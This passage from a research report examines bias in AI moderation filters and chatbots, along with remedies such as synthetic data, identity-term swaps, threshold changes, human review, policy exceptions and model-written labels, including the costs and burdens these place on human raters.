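| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 41% |
| The new method | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a refusal rate of 98%, only about six of the 300 prompts produce a usable answer. Those six may also be unusual, since the model refused the rest.

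In the new method, the user writes "I've attached my photo" and asks the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer an exam question. The photo gives no information about the user's knowledge or interests, so the researchers argue that an unbiased model should not change a character's job or the difficulty of an explanation because of the user's apparent gender or race. They do not count a change in the character's gender as bias, because it could be harmless personalisation.

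For the stories, another language model extracted details such as each character's job, education and personality. For two genders, the bias score for a job works out as

score = 100 × |share of its stories written for women − share written for men|

If 75% of the stories about nurses were for women and 25% were for men, "nurse" would score 50. The researchers averaged these scores across all the details.

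All 20 models tested showed differences. Characters were more often mechanics in stories for men and nurses in stories for women, and more often health workers in stories for Black users and lawyers in stories for White users. GPT-5 had a gender score of 14.5, which corresponds to an average split of about 57 to 43. The highest score was 48.0, for the open model InternVL3.5-14B. The four commercial models averaged 19.0 across gender and race, compared with 29.3 for the open models.

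These scores probably overstate the bias somewhat. By the published formula, a job that appears in only one story scores 100, so even a model whose stories didn't depend on the photograph would score above zero. Models that generate a wider variety of jobs could also score higher for that reason alone. Comparing these scores with scores for randomly shuffled photographs would show how much of each is due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the familiar stereotypes about nurses and mechanics.

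The differences were smaller for explanations and exam questions. GPT-5's gender score for explanations was 3.6, meaning it gave one gender the more technical of two explanations about 52% of the time. A model's bias on one task poorly predicted its bias on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. So a chatbot that answers exam questions equally well for everyone may still give men and women different stories.

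## What reduces a filter's bias, and what does each remedy ask of raters?

Researchers have found several ways to make filters more accurate, but have seldom measured whether these methods also make filters fairer. One of the clearest drops in wrongful flags came from a method in which a language model writes exceptions to a policy using only a few hundred labelled examples. Language models can also replace many of the people who label training data, although developers still need people to test the results and judge contested speech.

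### Balanced synthetic sentences

An early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct such mistakes, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group, such as Latinos, or an object, such as a black blanket. They labelled the sentences about groups hateful and those about objects safe. They believe the contrast taught the classifier that neither a group's name nor an insulting adjective is hateful by itself.

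Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This score, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures accuracy rather than bias, so it can rise when the classifier catches more hate, even if it still flags "black women." OpenAI did not publish error rates for each group before and after the change. The researchers report that the sentences reduced the bias somewhat but did not eliminate it. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's service showed the least bias when identity terms changed, but it is unclear from an audit two years later whether the templates were the reason.

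In the published example, the word "black" appears in both hateful and safe sentences, but "Latino" appears only in hateful ones. Unless the rest of the training data contains enough harmless sentences about Latinos, the classifier could learn to associate the word with hate. Adding plain sentences such as "My neighbour is Latino" would correct this more directly.

The templates determined the labels, so raters did not have to read the sentences. But the larger gain that followed, to 0.843, came from 60,000 labelled texts from users. If active learning had chosen all of these texts, and the share that broke a rule had been the same as in OpenAI's experiment, about 24,000 would have broken one.

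OpenAI also trained the classifier to represent public examples and 100,000 unlabelled texts from users in similar ways, so that what it learned from the public examples would apply to users' texts. When the public examples were the only labelled data, this raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.491 and the score for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. But it lowered the score for hate when the training data included the synthetic sentences, and again when it included the labelled texts from users. The method is therefore most useful before a developer has labels of its own.

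### Swapping identity terms in the training data

Google used a more general method for ShieldGemma. A language model searched the labelled texts for identity terms, such as "male" or "Japanese". When it found one, the developers picked another term from the same category at random and had a language model rewrite the text around it. People removed the bad copies, and the rest kept the original label.

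If a hateful text about Japanese people and a copy that names Nigerians instead have the same label, a filter trained on both is less likely to base its decision on nationality. Swapping group names might also help groups that filters fail to protect, such as Latinos, if the training data contains little hate against them. But it would add only insults that fit any group, not those aimed specifically at Latinos.

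*ShieldGemma* reports no measurement of fairness before or after the swaps. Its developers acknowledge that swapping identity groups may still change the labels, which they attribute largely to biases in the underlying model's training data.

Some evidence suggests that the general method works. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) used a similar method at LinkedIn and improved a counterfactual fairness score on two text classification tasks. However, a counterfactual test measures what this training teaches, so a better score does not show that the classifier is fairer in other respects. The method also depends on a good list of identity terms, because a filter might learn to treat "Muslim" and "Christian" alike and still react to "mosque" if the list omits it.

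A cruder method, which Garg and colleagues call blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the text. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become identical and must get the same score, though that score could still be high enough to block both. The method also removes information the classifier sometimes needs, such as the difference between the insult "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

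Swapping takes people less work than labelling new text, because they only have to check that each copy makes sense. But each copy of a hateful text is another hateful text that someone has to read. Google does not report how many copies people checked.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce over-blocking because it needs no new labels, but it lets more harmful text through. Google advises developers who use ShieldGemma to adjust the threshold for their own products because the model may be too cautious.

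A developer could raise the threshold only for texts about a group that the filter over-blocks. Hardt and colleagues showed how separate thresholds can help equalise error rates. In an invented example, a filter wrongly flags 12% of harmless texts about group A and 8% of those about everyone else, and it catches 90% of the hateful texts about each. The developer raises the threshold for texts about A until the filter wrongly flags only 8% of the harmless ones, but it then catches only 82% of the hateful ones. If 2% of 100,000 texts about A are hateful, the filter wrongly flags 3,920 fewer harmless texts but misses another 160 hateful ones, all of which attack the group that the change was meant to help.

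How much protection a filter loses under a stricter limit on false positives also depends on how it distributes its scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares guard models that reason before giving a verdict with a small classifier that gives only a label. When very few false positives were allowed, the small classifier still caught far more harmful text, because the reasoning models' scores had moved towards the extremes. Suppose a guard model gives a score of 0.99 to 900 of 1,000 harmful texts and to 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, and scores everything else near zero. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 gives the same 5% false positive rate, and a threshold above 0.99 blocks nothing, so a developer who wants a 1% rate has no useful setting.

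Using two filters in sequence can reduce this trade-off. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small classifier that flags anything possibly relevant, then has a slower reasoning model decide how to handle the flagged text. The second model can clear harmless texts without involving a person. It cannot catch harmful texts that the first one missed, so the first model's threshold for flagging has to be low.

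### Sending borderline cases to people

Developers can also ask people to check the decisions a filter is least sure about. This works only if the filter tends to be unsure when it is wrong, and that depends partly on who labelled its training data. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained some hate-speech classifiers on people's labels and others on labels from language models. The classifiers trained on people's labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with confidence above 90%. The share was 11% to 30% with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% with labels from Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

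If reviewers checked every decision with a confidence of 90% or less, they would see at least 86% of the mistakes made by a classifier trained on people's labels. If the classifier were trained on Qwen's labels, they might see as few as 61%. A developer that saves money by using model-written labels may therefore catch fewer errors in human review.

Unlike labelling a training set, review also creates work for as long as the filter is in use. Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses a day and 1% are borderline. Checking those would take 143 people a day at the pace Sama reported for its raters in Kenya, 70 passages a shift, and 40 people at the fastest pace the workers described, 250 passages. People are also too slow to check a response while the user waits, so their corrections would mainly help with appeals and training the next version.

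### Writing exceptions into the policy

Some newer filters read a written policy each time they check a text. A short policy doesn't settle many cases, such as a slur inside a quotation. Badhe and Tiwari argue in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) that a model then relies on keywords and wrongly flags many posts that mention minorities. Their method, LEDGER, adds a list of more specific rules without changing the policy or the filter.

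The filter first classifies 240 to 480 labelled texts using the policy alone. A second model analyses the filter's mistakes and writes rules, each with a condition for when it does not apply. For example, a rule might allow a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, unless the writer then endorses the insult. Within each section of the policy, the filter checks exceptions before the rules that define a violation.

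A new rule can also spoil verdicts that were already correct. The filter therefore names the rule behind each verdict, and LEDGER counts what each rule fixed and what it broke:

change in accuracy = (mistakes fixed − new mistakes) / number of texts

A rule that fixes 60 mistakes in 1,000 texts but creates 45 new ones improves accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. LEDGER keeps reliable rules, rewrites harmful ones and deletes those that the filter never uses.

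Badhe and Tiwari tested the method on two hate-speech collections and on contract terms. Average F1 scores rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and false positive rates for protected groups fell by 24.1 points in the best case. This is direct evidence of fewer wrongful flags. But their main measure also counts an offensive post as a false positive if the filter calls it hateful, so some of the improvement may come from milder verdicts on offensive posts. The method also limits the false positive rate for all protected groups combined, so one group could fare worse while the overall rate improves.

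The method needs far fewer labels than training a classifier does, but the choice of raters matters more because a few hundred judgements determine which exceptions exist. If most of the raters misread a dialect, their labels give the method no basis for adding an exception for it.

Adding general definitions to a policy seems to help less. When Chance and Chang gave language models explanations of how reclaimed slurs differ from derogatory ones, the models' justifications changed more than their verdicts. Badhe and Tiwari's rules may work better because they address mistakes the filter made, though the two studies used different texts and models.

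A filter that reads a policy can still have trouble applying it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the larger model was given several policies at once, it got every verdict right 46.3% of the time. Most of its individual verdicts could still have been right, since a model that judged ten policies independently, with 93% accuracy on each, would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. The document's only fairness test measures whether the model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, not whether it flags harmless text about some groups more than others.

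### Can models label as well as people?

Hakimi and colleagues compared labels from people with labels from language models on German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled about 26,000. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each set of labels and tested them against the crowd workers' majority judgement.

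| Training labels | Cost | F1 score, averaged over both classes | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.725–0.740 | 2.13 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 | 2.15 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | Run on the researchers' own computers | 0.724–0.748 | 3.23 |

GPT-5.2's labels produced the better classifier in three of the four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. Much of the benefit came from the number of labels, since the results were closer when both sources supplied 3,800.

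The wording of the task also mattered. The models did best when they answered the same two questions as the raters, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 22% of the comments with the two questions and 30% when it had to decide in a single step. People also had trouble with a single question, agreeing only slightly more often than chance in an early pilot (kappa of 0.175).

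Even with two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than people did. Qwen3.5 had the same problem. A filter trained on the models' labels could block legitimate criticism of border policy. The study cannot show whether immigrants would agree with either set of labels, because most of the crowd workers were White and all lived in Germany.

Other results suggest a similar level of agreement. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same hate label as people for 86.4% of an existing collection of machine-written texts and 87.6% of a new sample. In the existing collection, it caught 92% of the texts that people labeled hateful, but people disagreed with 18% of its hate labels.

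A classifier can tolerate many wrong labels if they are scattered. The small classifier in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* stayed accurate even after the researchers corrupted a large share of its training labels. But if a model consistently flags comments about border control by mistake, a classifier trained on its labels can learn that mistake as a rule.

### Whose judgements do models reproduce?

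Overall agreement can hide differences between groups of raters. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale. They compared the whole spread of ratings, using

similarity = 1 − distance/4

where the distance is the share of ratings that would have to move, multiplied by how many points each would move. If half of a group rates a text 1 and half rates it 2, a model that is certain of 1 has a distance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.875.

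On average, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Chatbot-style models' ratings were 0.047 less similar to Black raters' than to White raters', a gap equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The models' ratings were equally close to men's and women's.

In an earlier study, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) found the same racial pattern. They compared two models' ratings with about 220,000 human labels in five collections of offensive or hateful text. The table shows how closely GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated with the average ratings of White and Black raters.

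| Collection | White raters | Black raters | Black share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 34% |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 13% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 9% |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 7% |
| SBIC | 0.59 | 0.45 | 4% |

Part of the gap may arise because there were fewer Black raters than White raters. An average based on few raters is less stable, which lowers its correlation with the model even if the model favours neither group. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because Hispanic raters were also few, and in SBIC their correlation with the model was slightly higher than White raters'.

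*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. Its three models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and the favoured group changed from one collection to the next. In NLPositionality, for instance, the models agreed more often with non-White raters, but this comparison put all non-White raters in one group. In the same collection, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini matched Asian raters almost as well as White raters, but Black raters much less well.

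Both studies found that demographics explain little of whether a model agrees with a particular rater. How much people disagree about the text matters far more. As with human raters, though, a small difference between groups can affect a filter trained on thousands of labels. All three studies used ratings from POPQUORN, so their findings are not fully independent.

The closest group may also depend on the model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small models with raters from the 21-country study of offensive comments. One version of Llama was closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural region, and one version of Qwen to younger Arab men.

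It is unclear how much of this comes from earlier raters. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. The gap between White and Black raters was larger in these models, at 0.089. Later training, which often uses raters' judgements, is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But a model can pass on raters' mistakes if, like WildGuard, it learns from an older classifier's labels.

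### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Occhipinti and colleagues found that chatbot-style models usually became worse at predicting Black raters' judgements when asked to judge a text as a Black rater would. A developer might try such a prompt if a model's default judgements resemble those of White raters. Similarity to Black raters fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074, and by 0.087 when the prompt described a Black woman.

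The models seemed to exaggerate differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters judged the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but asking models to answer as a Black rater raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet asking models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The researchers conclude that the prompts triggered a stereotype about who takes offence. A developer with no Black raters therefore cannot make up for their absence by asking a model to answer as one.

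### Has the reading gone away?

These studies measured cost and accuracy, but not how much harmful material people read or how they felt afterwards. Hakimi and colleagues give reducing exposure as one reason for their work, and their published numbers allow a rough estimate of the reduction. Raters read comments at least 8,150 times in total, because several people read each comment in the test set. Having a model label the training comments would have removed 3,800 of those readings, or 47%. The remaining readings were for the test set, which the researchers still wanted people to label.

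The saving grows with the size of the training set. Having people label all 24,774 training comments would have taken about six and a half times as many readings for training, with no change to the test set. Labelling only a selection of texts also saves reading. ShieldGemma's raters would have read about nine times as many texts if they had labelled everything Google gathered, though the selection favoured difficult cases.

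Some of the human work also moves from labelling to testing. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers needed little separate labelling, but people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype. Nobody has shown whether testing is easier on people, hour for hour, than labelling.

Hakimi and colleagues also found that active learning gave no reliable advantage over picking comments at random in a collection that a language model had already narrowed to comments about immigration. A developer with a similarly narrowed collection could pick comments at random, which avoids concentrating the most hostile ones in raters' batches, without making the filter worse. This may not hold for unfiltered text, where harmful examples are much rarer.

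Less exposure to harmful content can also mean less income for raters, because a model that labels 26,000 comments for $28 competes directly with people who rely on this work.

### Overt harm and contested speech

The case for replacing raters is strongest for the most graphic material, because it probably poses the greatest risk to the people who read it and there is usually less dispute about how to label it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models recognised overt harm, such as violence, more reliably than unsafe financial advice. Their consistency also varied with the language and style of the text.

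A developer would still have to check the models' labels, but a small sample can be enough. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking 400 chosen at random estimates the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the model has labelled 10,000 texts or 10 million. Each language and category of harm would need its own sample. Even so, people would read hundreds of graphic texts in each category instead of tens of thousands.

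When speech is contested, a developer also needs to know how raters disagree. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), models labelling posts about American elections agreed with one another more than people did. That consistency is useful when a question has a clear answer, but on a disputed joke it can make one view look like a consensus. Adding more models may not help if they share a weakness. *StereoTales* (2026) found that models from American, European and Chinese companies rated stereotypes about some of the same characteristics as less harmful than people did.

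Correcting a filter after training may not restore views that the original labels left out. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three ways of improving a hate-speech classifier after its training data had been reduced to majority labels. None recovered accuracy on contested posts, and the researchers argue that the affected communities need to be represented during labeling.

This does not require people to label everything. Seven members of a community could each judge 300 disputed posts, or 2,100 readings in total, and a developer could use their answers to write exceptions and test the filter. Chance and colleagues warn against treating such a group as having a single view, so the developer would also need to keep each person's answers. Some posts would attack the raters' own community. A model could first remove the most violent of these if they raise no disputed question,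 and the raters could skip others without losing pay.
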